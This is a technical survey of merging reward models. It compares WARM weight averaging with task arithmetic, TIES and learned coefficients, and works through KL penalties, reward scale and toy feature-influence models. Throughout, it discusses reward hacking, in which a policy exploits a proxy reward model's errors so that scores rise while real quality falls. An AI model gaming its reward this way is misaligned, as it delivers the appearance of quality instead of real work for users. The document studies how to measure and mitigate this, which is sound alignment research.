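# Merging reward models: Fisher weighting, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and learned coefficients compared with a plain average

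## Reward models, reward hacking and what merging is for

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number instead of text. This score should track how much a human judge would like the answer. Human judgements are slow and expensive, so developers use the scores to train another language model, known as the policy, or to pick among its answers. Because the scores contain errors, enough pressure towards high scores leads a policy to produce answers that score well for the wrong reasons.

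Model merging is one proposed remedy. It combines the weights of several trained networks (the numbers that training adjusts) into one network, without further training. The simplest method, the plain mean, averages each weight across several reward models. More elaborate methods give some weights more influence, trim or randomly drop small changes, or fit the mixing proportions to data. These methods may make a reward model harder to exploit, or only better at predicting preferences on familiar data, and there is little direct evidence to show which.

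### How a reward model learns

The training data consist of pairs. A person, or another language model, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developer takes a language model that already follows instructions, replaces its output layer with one that gives a single number, and adjusts the weights to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

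Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The formula uses σ of the score gap as the probability that a judge picks the higher-scoring answer. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's actual choice.

Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1, σ(1) is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the gap is −1, σ(−1) is 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give 0.31 again, because only the gap enters the formula. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that this objective constrains the differences between scores but not their absolute values.

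Doubling every score does change the loss. A correct gap of 1 becomes 2 and the loss falls to 0.13, while a wrong gap of −1 becomes −2 and the loss rises to 2.13. The size of the gaps therefore reflects the model's confidence. If a model orders 75% of pairs correctly, always with the same gap, its loss is lowest when that gap is about 1.1, where σ equals 0.75. Multiplying all scores by the same positive number doesn't change preference accuracy, the share of pairs in the right order, so two reward models can have identical accuracy and very different scales.

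### Reward hacking and the gold judge

Developers use a reward model in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In both cases, reward hacking occurs when the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

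Observing this requires a separate measure of answer quality. Collecting enough human judgements costs too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which the optimisation never used.

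They plotted both scores against the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the log-ratio between each answer's new probability and its old one. For best-of-N, it equals log N − (N − 1)/N, so picking the best of 8 answers gives a divergence of about 1.2, the best of 1,000 about 5.9, and the best of 60,000 about 10.

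Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward under best-of-N follows d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and the constants a and b depend on the proxy. The reward rises to a peak at d = a/(2b) and then falls. They chose this form using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to N = 60,000. Under reinforcement learning the fit was d(a − b·log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger proxies had a smaller b and so a later, higher peak. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for a similar effect, so KL is a poor measure for comparing optimisers, though a fair one for comparing reward models under the same optimiser.

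Part of the shortfall is plain selection on noise. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then an answer that stands t points above average on the proxy stands, in expectation, only

t × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

above average on the gold score. When the noise varies as much as the gold score itself, half of the apparent gain is real. But noise of this kind can only slow the gold reward down. It cannot make it fall. Gao and colleagues put the fall down mainly to answers unlike the proxy's training data, where a rule such as "longer is better" has stopped holding and the proxy still applies it.

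More preference data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data added less than the one before. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fits almost equally well. The paper's theory also puts an upper limit on the gain from a given set of comparisons, however the proxy is fitted. Under that theory, merging reward models trained on the same dataset can bring the gain closer to the limit but cannot raise the limit. However, the theory treats the quality of each answer as an independent random draw, which leaves out whatever a reward model has already learned from pre-training.

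The gold judge is useful only to the extent that it does not share the proxy's mistakes. The optimiser must not have access to its scores. In a merging experiment, whoever sets the merging coefficients should not see them either, because tuning against the judge effectively makes it part of the proxy. Two reward models built on the same pre-trained network may also overrate the same answers. Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 architecture throughout, and they name correlation between reward models as one reason why results from their synthetic setting might not transfer. Aouad and colleagues took gold and proxy models from different families. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), who introduced weight averaging for reward models in *WARM*, scored their policies with a "control" model that had a larger architecture and separate pre-training.

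When the gold judge also supplied the training labels, though, its biases count as quality by definition. The test then measures how far the proxy departs from the labels, without showing whether the labels match what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

### Why averaging weights works at all

Naively averaging the weights of independently trained networks usually fails badly. A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, and its hidden units have no natural order: swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, does not change the function the network computes. Two networks trained separately will generally have their units in unrelated orders, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated features. Song and Zheng (2026) give this explanation for the failure in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*.

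A common starting point removes most of the difficulty. If two models begin as copies of one pre-trained network, each unit already has a role, and a short fine-tuning leaves it there. The models then tend to show linear mode connectivity, a property that Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, defined with a simple test. Take two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and walk along the straight line between them:

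θ(α) = (1 − α)·θ₁ + α·θ₂, with α running from 0 to 1

To test whether two models are linearly connected, researchers measure the network's error at steps along the straight line between their weights. The barrier is how far the highest error on the line rises above the error at the endpoints, and the models count as linearly connected when it is close to zero. Frankle and colleagues checked 30 evenly spaced points between copies of a network trained with different random noise. For reward models, Ramé and colleagues found that an interpolated model's preference accuracy was at least as high as the average of the two models' separate accuracies, weighted in the same proportions.

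Song and Zheng give a bound that shows why the starting point matters. If L limits how sharply the loss surface can curve, then

loss(average) − average of the two losses ≤ (L/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Halving the distance between the models cuts the maximum possible damage from merging to a quarter. Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint lie much closer together than models trained from scratch. The bound is probably far too loose to predict the loss of any real merge, since the worst-case curvature of a large network can be very high, but it correctly indicates that merging does less damage when the models are closer.

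*Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) argues that one can treat a network as linear in its weights near the starting weights θ₀. For a reward model, this means r(θ₀ + δ) ≈ r(θ₀) + g·δ, where δ is the change from fine-tuning and g is the gradient of the score. Under this approximation, averaging the changes from several models also averages their scores. The plain average therefore approximates a prediction ensemble, in which one runs all the models and averages their scores, but it requires running only one model.

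A low barrier on test pairs shows that the merged model still works on answers like those in the test. An optimiser searches beyond such answers, so none of this is evidence about reward hacking yet.

### Cancelling errors and adding skills

People merge models for two purposes, which the literature does not always distinguish. The first is to make the individual errors of reward models trained for the same task cancel out. The second is to combine different skills, for example by merging a reward model for general conversation with a language model tuned on mathematics. Ramé and colleagues list variance reduction and combining abilities as separate benefits of weight averaging.

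The effect of averaging depends on how the models differ, as a toy case with two weights shows. Each model's change from the common start is a pair of numbers. Two reward models trained on the same preferences might have changes (1.0, 0.4) and (1.0, −0.4). The shared part is probably signal and the disagreement is probably an accident of the run, so their mean, (1.0, 0), is the desired result. If the conversation model has the change (1, 0) and the mathematics model (0, 1), their mean is (0.5, 0.5), which leaves each skill at half strength. Adding these changes instead gives (1, 1) and restores both skills, but adding the two reward models' changes gives (2.0, 0), double the shift on which they agreed.

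Disagreement between models is mostly noise when they share a task, but when their tasks differ, it is information that the merge should keep. Task arithmetic, TIES and DARE became known for merging models with different tasks, and Song and Zheng present them as ways to combine specialised models. Their success there doesn't show whether they beat the plain mean at cancelling errors, where there is already a good argument for using the plain mean. In the noise formula above, averaging the scores of four reward models with independent noise cuts the noise variance to a quarter and raises the real share of the proxy's gain from one half to four fifths. This result depends on independence, because averaging does not reduce errors that all four models share.

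Models with different skills may also lie further apart. In *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training* (2023), language models went through extra pre-training before fine-tuning. The subject domain of that pre-training greatly affected how well the models stayed connected, but longer pre-training did not necessarily weaken the connection.

### The scale of the rewards

Merging changes the ranking of answers and can also stretch or shrink all the scores. Whether this change of scale matters depends on the optimiser.

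For best-of-N it makes no difference. Multiply every score by the same positive constant and the highest-scoring answer is still the highest. Reinforcement learning usually has a second term in its objective, a penalty on the distance from the starting policy:

maximise (average reward) − β × KL

The number β is the KL coefficient. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty is needed because a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. A second textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), derives the exact solution, which shifts the starting policy towards high-reward answers. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). Only the ratio r/β appears, so doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β.

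If the starting policy gives two answers with equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5, the optimal policy gives the better-scoring answer 88% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.33 from the starting policy. Doubling the rewards without changing β raises these figures to 98% and 0.60. The reward model still ranks the answers the same way, but the divergence almost doubles. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports a matching pattern in real training runs, where a looser penalty brought higher rewards and a larger departure from the original policy.

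A merge that shrinks the scores instead keeps the policy closer to its start, so the policy may look less hacked only because it has moved less. The plain mean may shrink scores. In a simplified model that Ramé and colleagues analyse, a feature that each training run learns with probability p has weight p in a prediction ensemble but p² in a weight average. At p = 0.5, these weights are 0.5 and 0.25. Merges that add changes together can enlarge the scores.

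Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxies only after the experiments. They reasoned that this would probably not affect reinforcement learning, because their training algorithm is insensitive to the scale of the loss. But they had set the KL penalty to zero in nearly all runs, and with a penalty, the scale of the rewards affects how far the policy drifts from its starting point. When they did vary the penalty, it worked like early stopping, changing where the policy ended up on the curve of gold reward against KL but not the curve itself. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings, and there is some evidence that the penalty coefficient can also improve results. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that lowering the coefficient in steps during training gave a notable improvement over a fixed one,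 with no change to how the reward model ranked answers. A merge that happened to enlarge the rewards might therefore produce part of such a gain without judging answers any better.

A fair comparison therefore first puts the merged models on a common scale, for instance by dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation on answers from the starting policy. Dividing by a constant corrects only a uniform change in scale, so if a merge compresses the gaps among the best answers more than the gaps among the rest, a difference caused by the merge remains. It is safer to train with several KL coefficients for each reward model and compare the gold reward at equal KL.

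## The plain mean: the WARM experiments

WARM (weight averaged reward models), which Ramé and colleagues published in January 2024, trains several reward models on the same preferences and takes the plain mean of their weights. The mean has no coefficients to tune, so a more elaborate merge is worth the extra work only if it performs better.

### The recipe

The models in a WARM merge must be close enough for their weights to average well, but different enough for some of their errors to cancel.

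To keep the models' weights close together, every run shares the same pre-training and starts with the same output head. Ramé and colleagues make this head by linear probing, in which they freeze the language model and train only the final layer. Fine-tuning from a random head tends to distort the pre-trained features, and models distorted in different ways perform poorly when averaged.

To make the models differ, Ramé and colleagues shuffle the data separately for each run and draw the training settings from a short list. The learning rate is 0.00001, 0.00004 or 0.0001, and the dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random) is 5% or 10%. Before reward training, the language model spends 12,000 steps learning to write summaries, and each run starts from a checkpoint saved after 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 of those steps. Starting from a much earlier checkpoint would have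 made the reward models far less accurate. They call this use of different checkpoints Baklava, after the diamond shape of the diagram it produces.

They launched ten runs of 10,000 steps each. An average of M models takes M times as much training as a single reward model.

The reward models were PaLM-XXS networks that scored summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, which holds 123,000 posts. Variants of GPT-3 had written the training summaries, and PaLM-L, a much larger Google model from the same family as the reward models, chose the better summary in each pair. It saw each pair in both orders so that position would not affect the result. For the out-of-distribution test, Ramé and colleagues built 92,000 new pairs from summaries by several PaLM-XS policies, sampled at high temperature for variety. Some policies had only been pre-trained, some had also been trained to summarise,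 and some had then gone through reinforcement learning.

On these pairs, averaging two reward models raised preference accuracy by less than one percentage point. The published curves all lie between about 75.8% and 76.5%. The gains were clearest when the two models differed more, such as in learning rate or starting checkpoint. Averaging two checkpoints from a single run would have taken much less compute, but it did worse, and Ramé and colleagues dropped the idea. A prediction ensemble of the same two models had nearly the same accuracy as the weight average, as expected if the network is close to linear in its weights.

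### Best-of-N: better selection, but no hacking

Two models evaluated the policies, without human raters. A PaLM-XS reward model, which ordered 80.1% of the out-of-distribution pairs correctly, provided the gold reward. PaLM-L, which had supplied the training labels, compared pairs of answers directly.

In the best-of-N tests, a PaLM-based policy wrote 8 summaries for each of 15,000 posts, and a T5-based policy wrote 1,000 summaries for each of 1,000 posts. The average of two reward models picked summaries with a higher gold reward than either model alone or an ensemble of the two, and an average of six did better still. With clean labels, the gain over the best single reward model was modest, at most about 0.35 on a scale where gold rewards ran from roughly 3 to 7. When PaLM-L compared summaries, those picked by WARM beat randomly chosen ones up to 92.5% of the time, and no other selection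 method won more than half of its comparisons against the six-model average.

Ramé and colleagues also tested the setup of Gao and colleagues, in which the gold model labels the training pairs. The averaged models still selected better summaries than the single models or the ensemble.

But the selected summaries kept improving as N rose to 1,000, even for the single reward models, so there was no late decline for a better reward model to prevent. These results show that the plain mean ranks a fixed policy's answers better. Only the reinforcement learning experiments optimized against it strongly enough to test its resistance to hacking.

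### Reinforcement learning: a later collapse and a higher peak

The reinforcement learning runs used a PaLM-XS policy, the REINFORCE algorithm and a KL coefficient of 0.003. The gold reward rose and then collapsed. With WARM as the proxy, the gold reward peaked higher and collapsed later, and an average of six reward models did better than an average of two.

In the best-known result from these runs, a policy trained for 3,500 steps on the six-model average beat a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model in 79.4% of PaLM-L's comparisons. It also beat the starting policy 99.8% of the time, the highest rate of any policy in the experiment. Because the checkpoint was the best one by this measure, part of the 79.4% may come from choosing a good moment to stop. But policies trained on an average of only two models also beat the same single-model policy over a wide range of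 training steps, so the advantage did not depend on that one checkpoint.

Averaging all ten models delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect that the last four models, which were the least accurate of the ten, kept the peak from rising.

The comparison with prediction ensembles is less complete. Ramé and colleagues ran only a two-model ensemble, to limit compute. Its policies still began to hack early and reached clearly lower gold rewards than policies trained on the weight average of two models, even though the two proxies had almost equal preference accuracy. But the study did not compare an average of six models with an ensemble of six, so the benefit of using more models can't be separated from the benefit of averaging weights in that comparison.

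If averaging shrinks the scores, that alone could delay the collapse. But Ramé and colleagues also found that the averaged models gave a higher gold reward at the same KL. Shrinking all scores uniformly has the same effect as strengthening the KL penalty, so it should not produce that result if, as Gao and colleagues found, the penalty mainly affects how far a policy moves along its curve of gold reward against KL.

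They also tried coefficients of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01, and the best value was lower for WARM than for a single reward model. They take this as evidence that a policy can move further from its start before it begins to exploit the averaged model. But the best coefficient would also be lower if the averaged model gave smaller scores. The study doesn't put the reward models' scores on a common scale, so the result can't distinguish between these explanations.

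Policies could still exploit the averaged model. WARM delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and with the weakest penalty some policies' gold rewards fell from a peak near 10 to below zero.

### Training on flipped labels

Weight averages and prediction ensembles have nearly equal accuracy on clean data, which makes it hard to see how they differ. To make the difference visible, Ramé and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected summaries in 25% of the training pairs. They trained two reward models with identical settings but different data orders, then compared the weight average with the ensemble on four groups of pairs.

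| Pairs | Approximate range of accuracy | Weight average compared with ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs with flipped labels | 45–49% | Clearly lower |
| Training pairs with correct labels | 89–90% | Slightly lower |
| New in-distribution pairs | 77–78% | Similar or higher |
| Out-of-distribution pairs | 71–72% | Higher |

Accuracy on the flipped pairs measures agreement with the wrong label, so lower is better. A model can agree with many of these labels only by memorising the pairs. The average had memorised fewer of them than the ensemble and was also slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training pairs, but it matched or beat the ensemble on new data. Ramé and colleagues found the same pattern with other pairs of models, where the average's accuracy was up to about 6 points lower than the ensemble's on flipped pairs and up to about 2 points higher on out-of-distribution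 pairs.

The policies also benefited. In the best-of-N test with T5, the largest gain over the best single reward model was about 0.6, up from 0.35 with clean labels. In reinforcement learning, WARM again reached higher gold rewards than the single models and the ensemble, this time with a KL coefficient of 0.01.

Real preference data contain many disputed labels. Ramé and colleagues cite 72.6% agreement among the people who labelled data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback. But random flips are a favourable case for averaging, because they follow no rule and each run tends to memorise a different set of them. Tired or rushed labellers make mistakes that follow a rule, such as choosing the longer or more polite answer, and every run can learn the same rule.

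### Why a weight average favours features that most runs learn

To explain the flipped-label result, Ramé and colleagues use a toy reward model with two layers. The lower layer extracts features of the answer, and the output head gives each feature a weight. A training run either learns a feature completely, so that its lower-layer value and head weight are both 1, or misses it, so that both are 0. A feature's influence on the score is its value multiplied by its weight.

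Suppose one run learns a feature and another misses it. The ensemble computes the two influences separately and averages them:

(1 × 1 + 0 × 0) / 2 = 1/2

The weight average first averages each layer and then multiplies:

(1 + 0)/2 × (1 + 0)/2 = 1/4

If both runs learn the feature, its influence is 1 with either method. Averaging the weights therefore halves a feature's influence, relative to the ensemble, when only one of the two runs has learned it.

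With many runs, the same reasoning gives a feature that each run learns with probability p the weights stated earlier, p in the ensemble and p² in the weight average. The weight is p² in the weight average because the lower layer's value and the head's both tend to p, and their product is p². In the ensemble, a feature that 90% of runs learn therefore has 4.5 times the influence of one that 20% learn (0.9/0.2), compared with 20.25 times in the weight average (0.81/0.04).

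These figures are for an unlimited number of models. With M models, the same assumptions give an expected influence of p² + p(1 − p)/M, which equals p for a single model and falls towards p² as M grows.

| Merge | Influence at p = 0.9 | Influence at p = 0.2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of any size | 0.900 | 0.200 | 4.5 |
| Weight average of 2 | 0.855 | 0.120 | 7.1 |
| Weight average of 6 | 0.825 | 0.067 | 12.4 |
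| Weight average of 10 | 0.819 | 0.056 | 14.6 |
| Unlimited weight average | 0.810 | 0.040 | 20.25 |

Going from six models to ten barely changes the influence of a common feature. So if the toy model is roughly right, smaller scores are unlikely to be the main reason the ten-model average delayed hacking for longer.

The formula also fits the earlier finding that the two methods usually behave alike. When many models are merged, the methods differ by p − p², which is zero for a feature that every run learns and largest for one that half of the runs learn. Models that share their pre-training will have most features in common, so the difference should usually be small.

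The derivation needs strong assumptions. The features don't overlap, each appears in the input with only a little noise, and each run's head is optimal for the features that run has learned, which requires unlimited training data. The derivation also assumes that the task is to sort single inputs into two classes, whereas a reward model learns from pairs. It assumes that a run learns each feature fully or not at all, although WARM's runs start from a network that already has most of its features and adjust them gradually. Ramé and colleagues add that similar assumptions for a network with L layers would give p to the power L. Taken literally, this would leave a feature that 90% of runs learn with 3% of its influence after 32 layers, which is hard to reconcile with how closely the average and the ensemble agreed on clean data. Ramé and colleagues leave weaker assumptions to future work.

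A larger problem is that the formula alone doesn't explain why weight averaging would reduce reward hacking. In the toy model, every feature points to the correct label, so reducing the influence of rare features brings no benefit. Reducing their influence helps only if the features that few runs learn are mostly those that memorise bad labels. The flipped-label test supports this assumption for random errors. In other cases, the rare feature might be a subtle sign of quality that most runs missed, and squaring would suppress it while leaving a shared preference for long answers at full strength.

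Ramé and colleagues also argue that the averaged reward should be smoother, meaning that small changes in an answer change its score less, and that smooth rewards make reinforcement learning more stable. This could help explain why the policies differed much more than their reward models did in accuracy. Ramé and colleagues cite earlier work on smooth rewards to support the argument, but do not measure the smoothness of their own rewards.

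### The models were not all included

A WARM merge weights its models equally, but not every trained model is included. Ramé and colleagues ranked their ten reward models by accuracy on the 92,000 out-of-distribution pairs and added them to the average in that order, starting with the most accurate. The six-model merge therefore gives a weight of 1/6 to each of the six best models and zero to the other four, which is a coarse form of data-dependent weighting.

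Ramé and colleagues compared this order with others, including random orders and one that ran from worst to best. Adding the best models first worked reliably, but the order made little difference to accuracy, and nearly all the merges in the comparison scored between 75.2% and 76.8%. They guessed that a greedy procedure, which goes down the ranking and keeps a model only if adding it improves the accuracy of the average, might do better still, but they did not try it.

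Ramé and colleagues ranked the models on the same pairs they used to report accuracy. This probably inflates the figures very little, because with so many pairs the standard error of an accuracy near 76% is about 0.14 percentage points, if the pairs are independent. The content of the pairs matters more. They include answers from policies trained with reinforcement learning, labelled by PaLM-L, which later judged the final policies. Selecting models for the merge therefore drew indirectly, to some extent, on the judge's preferences on unfamiliar answers. The single-model baseline was picked from the same ranking and had the same advantage, so the 79.4% is fair in that respect. A developer with only ordinary preference data could not repeat the selection and might get a weaker merge.

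The ranking also did not always match how useful the reward models were. In the best-of-N test with T5 and clean labels, the second-ranked model selected better summaries than the first-ranked one.

### Equal-weight merging in other reward models

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, tested equal-weight merging on a different kind of reward model. Their model, URM, rates an answer on several attributes, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. It predicts a normal distribution for each attribute, with mean μ and standard deviation s, then combines the attributes into one score. They started from an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, Fsfairx-RM, and trained URM on HelpSteer 2, a dataset with separate ratings for each attribute.

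They compared three variants. The first has an ordinary output head that predicts a single number per attribute. The regression variant draws a random value from its predicted distribution and minimises the squared distance to the true rating. The likelihood variant adjusts the distribution's parameters, μ and s, to maximise the probability of the observed ratings. For each variant, they trained two models with different random seeds and averaged their weights equally.

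On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 answer pairs, merging improved the ordinary variant slightly and the regression variant considerably, but made the likelihood variant worse. Lou and colleagues suggest that merging adds noise to the weights, and that the regression variant is less affected by this noise because it was trained on randomly sampled scores.

Their own analysis points to another difference between the variants. The expected squared error of a sampled score is

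(μ − R)² + s²

This always falls when s shrinks, whatever the true rating is. In practice, the regression variant's spread shrank to around 0.01 by their estimate, so by the end of training the variant was close to an ordinary regression model. The likelihood variant kept a substantial spread. Equal averaging may therefore work better for models that predict a score than for models that predict a whole distribution, but two seeds are too few to confirm this. The random starts may also have given the two models different output heads, which WARM's recipe is designed to avoid.

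The paper's main results don't isolate the effect of merging either. The regression variant scored 89.9 on RewardBench, against 88.3 for the ordinary variant and 87.6 for the likelihood variant. But Lou and colleagues made the regression variant by merging two models and did not merge the likelihood variant, so some of the regression variant's lead may come from merging. They also did not compare policies trained or selected with merged and unmerged versions of the same model, so their evidence on merging is limited to preference accuracy.

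Their work also shows what a developer loses by merging. Disagreement among the members of an ensemble is a sign that a score may be unreliable. Lou and colleagues ran three URMs side by side and found much larger gaps between the scores on arithmetic problems with random numbers, which they used as unfamiliar inputs. The ensemble was more accurate on the answers where its members agreed. A merged model lacks this signal because it produces only one score. It could still predict its own uncertainty, as each URM does, but the likelihood variant, which was better at this, was the one that merging damaged. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge the loss of disagreement as a limitation of WARM, though they note that a simple average of an ensemble's scores often performs about as well as rules that use the disagreement.

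### Merging value models

A value model is a close relative of a reward model. It scores an unfinished answer by predicting the reward that the complete answer will receive, which makes it possible to guide a language model word by word. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Merge and Guide*, published in October 2025, merge value models that have learned different objectives, such as factual accuracy and completeness. If a user assigns the objectives importance weights μ₁, μ₂ and so on, which add up to 1, the simplest version of their merge is

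θ(merged) = μ₁θ₁ + μ₂θ₂ + …

When two objectives are equally important, this is the plain mean. Xie and colleagues report that value models fine-tuned from one checkpoint are linearly connected even when their objectives differ. They judge this by the rewards of text the language model writes under the merged model's guidance, a more practical test than accuracy on stored pairs. They also found that running the value models separately and combining their scores gave users relatively poor control over the balance between objectives.

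They expect the merged model to rank possible continuations much as the ensemble would, but not necessarily on the same scale. The scale matters in their method. At each step, the system chooses the token (a word or part of a word) with the highest value of

probability × exp(γ × V)

where V is the value model's score and γ sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose γ is 1, token A has probability 0.6 and score 1, and token B has probability 0.3 and score 2. The products are 1.63 and 2.22, so the system picks B. If merging halves both scores, the products become 0.99 and 0.82 and the system picks A, although the value model still ranks B higher. A developer who replaces an ensemble with a merged value model may therefore need to adjust γ as well.

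Xie and colleagues also use a simple formula to show when equal weights are the wrong choice. They apply it to language models trained on different rewards, but the reasoning is general. Suppose that each reward is highest at its own weights θᵢ and falls as kᵢ times the squared distance from them. When both rewards matter equally, the best compromise is

(k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂) / (k₁ + k₂)

The plain mean is optimal only if k₁ = k₂, meaning that both rewards fall equally steeply. If the first reward falls four times as steeply as the second, the best merge gives the first model 80% of the weight. The proposed remedy is to train each model on a mixture of the rewards before merging. WARM's models all learn from the same preferences, so there is less reason to expect the best merge to give one of them much more weight than the others.

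## How task arithmetic, TIES and DARE change the average

The plain mean treats every weight alike, however far training moved it and however many of the runs moved it. Task arithmetic, TIES and DARE work instead on the task vector, a model's fine-tuned weights minus the weights θ₀ of the shared starting model:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ₀

Each method combines the task vectors differently and adds the result to θ₀. As an example, suppose three reward models with four weights each, A, B and C, learned from the same preferences and changed their weights as follows.

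| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.02 |
| Model C | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.03 |
| Plain mean | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.133 | 0.013 |

All three runs raised weight 1 by a similar amount. Only run A changed weight 2, the runs moved weight 3 in different directions, and weight 4 hardly changed.

### Task arithmetic changes only the scale

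Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, add up the task vectors and multiply the sum by a coefficient λ:

θ(merged) = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_M)

They choose λ by trying several values on held-out data. If λ is 1/M, the starting weights cancel:

θ₀ + (1/M) Σ(θᵢ − θ₀) = (1/M) Σθᵢ

This equals the plain mean of the M models. Any other λ gives a point on the straight line through θ₀ and the plain mean, so for reward models with equal coefficients, task arithmetic adds only the choice of how far to move from θ₀ along that line.

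*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) recommends λ = 0.4 when there are no held-out data. In the example this gives (0.72, 0.36, 0.16, 0.016), 1.2 times the plain mean in every entry. For M models the factor is λM, so the same λ would multiply the mean of six models by 2.4 and the mean of ten by 4.

There is a reason to want some stretching. If M task vectors have the same length and any two of them have cosine c, their mean has

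√((1 + (M − 1)c)/M)

times the length of one of them. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks are usually close to orthogonal, with c near 0. The mean of ten such vectors has only 32% of the length of each, which leaves the merged model much nearer to its starting point than any of its members.

Lengthening the task vector may have little effect on a reward model. In the linear approximation, the merged score is the starting model's score plus λM times the average change that training made to it. If the starting model gives all answers about the same score, λ only rescales the rewards, which affects reinforcement learning but not preference accuracy or best-of-N. If the starting model already ranks answers, as WARM's does after linear probing, a larger λ also gives more weight to what the runs learned later.

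Unlike the plain mean, the formula needs one θ₀ for all the models. Ilharco and colleagues worked with models whose fine-tuning added no new parameters and left new output heads to future work, but every reward model has a new head. WARM's runs start from the same head, so the head has a well-defined task vector, but they start from three different checkpoints of the language model. A developer would have to subtract an earlier common ancestor of those checkpoints, and the task vectors would then contain some of the summarisation training as well as the reward training.

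### TIES: trim, elect, then average what agrees

Yadav and colleagues designed TIES, a three-step method, for merging models trained on different tasks. They argue that when such models are averaged, small, unimportant changes in some models dilute a large change in another, and changes with opposite signs cancel.

1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep the k% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
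2. **Elect.** For each weight, add up the surviving entries of all the models. The sign of the sum becomes the elected sign.
3. **Merge.** For each weight, average only the surviving entries that have the elected sign. Zeros do not count towards this average.

The merged model is θ₀ plus λ times the result. When there are no held-out data for tuning, Yadav and colleagues keep 20% of the entries and set λ to 1. They had first checked eleven fine-tuned models individually and found that each worked about as well with only the top 20% of its changes as with all of them.

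Keeping 20% of four entries would leave less than one, so the example keeps each model's two largest.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, trimmed | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B, trimmed | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Model C, trimmed | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | + | + | none |
| TIES merge, λ = 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

Weight 1 is the same as in the plain mean. Weight 2 is three times as large, at 0.9, because only A's entry survives. Weight 3 rises from 0.133 to 0.5 because C's change is slightly larger than B's opposing change, which is dropped.

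The vote makes the result sensitive to small differences. If B's change to weight 3 were −0.49, the sum would be 0.01 and TIES would return 0.5. If it were −0.51, the sum would be −0.01 and TIES would return −0.51. The plain mean differs by less than 0.01 between the two cases.

Choosing better signs can make the merged model considerably more accurate. When Yadav and colleagues replaced the elected signs with those from a model trained on all eleven tasks together, the merged model's average accuracy rose from 66.4% to 72.0%.

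### TIES brings back what a single run learned

If k of M runs make the same change, the plain mean scales it to k/M of its full size. TIES keeps it at full size even if only one run made it, as long as it survives trimming and opposing changes don't outweigh it. With six reward models, a change made in one run is therefore six times as large under TIES as under the plain mean, while a change made in all six is the same size under both.

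Choosing a smaller λ does not undo this, because λ multiplies the whole vector and leaves the ratios between changes the same. In the example, the change that only A made is half the size of the shared change in the plain mean and 1.5 times its size after TIES. The ratio is also 1.5 in model A alone, so merging with TIES does not improve the balance between these two weights compared with using A.

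WARM attributes its robustness to the p² effect, through which averaging weakens features that few runs learn. TIES reverses this effect in the same toy model, because a feature has full influence if at least one run learned it. Its expected influence is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^M. With six models, a feature that 90% of runs learn has an expected influence of almost exactly 1, and one that 20% learn has 0.74. The ratio between them is about 1.4, compared with 12.4 for the plain mean of six and 4.5 for a prediction ensemble. Adding models makes this worse. With ten, the ratio falls to 1.1, because some run is more likely to have learned the rare feature.

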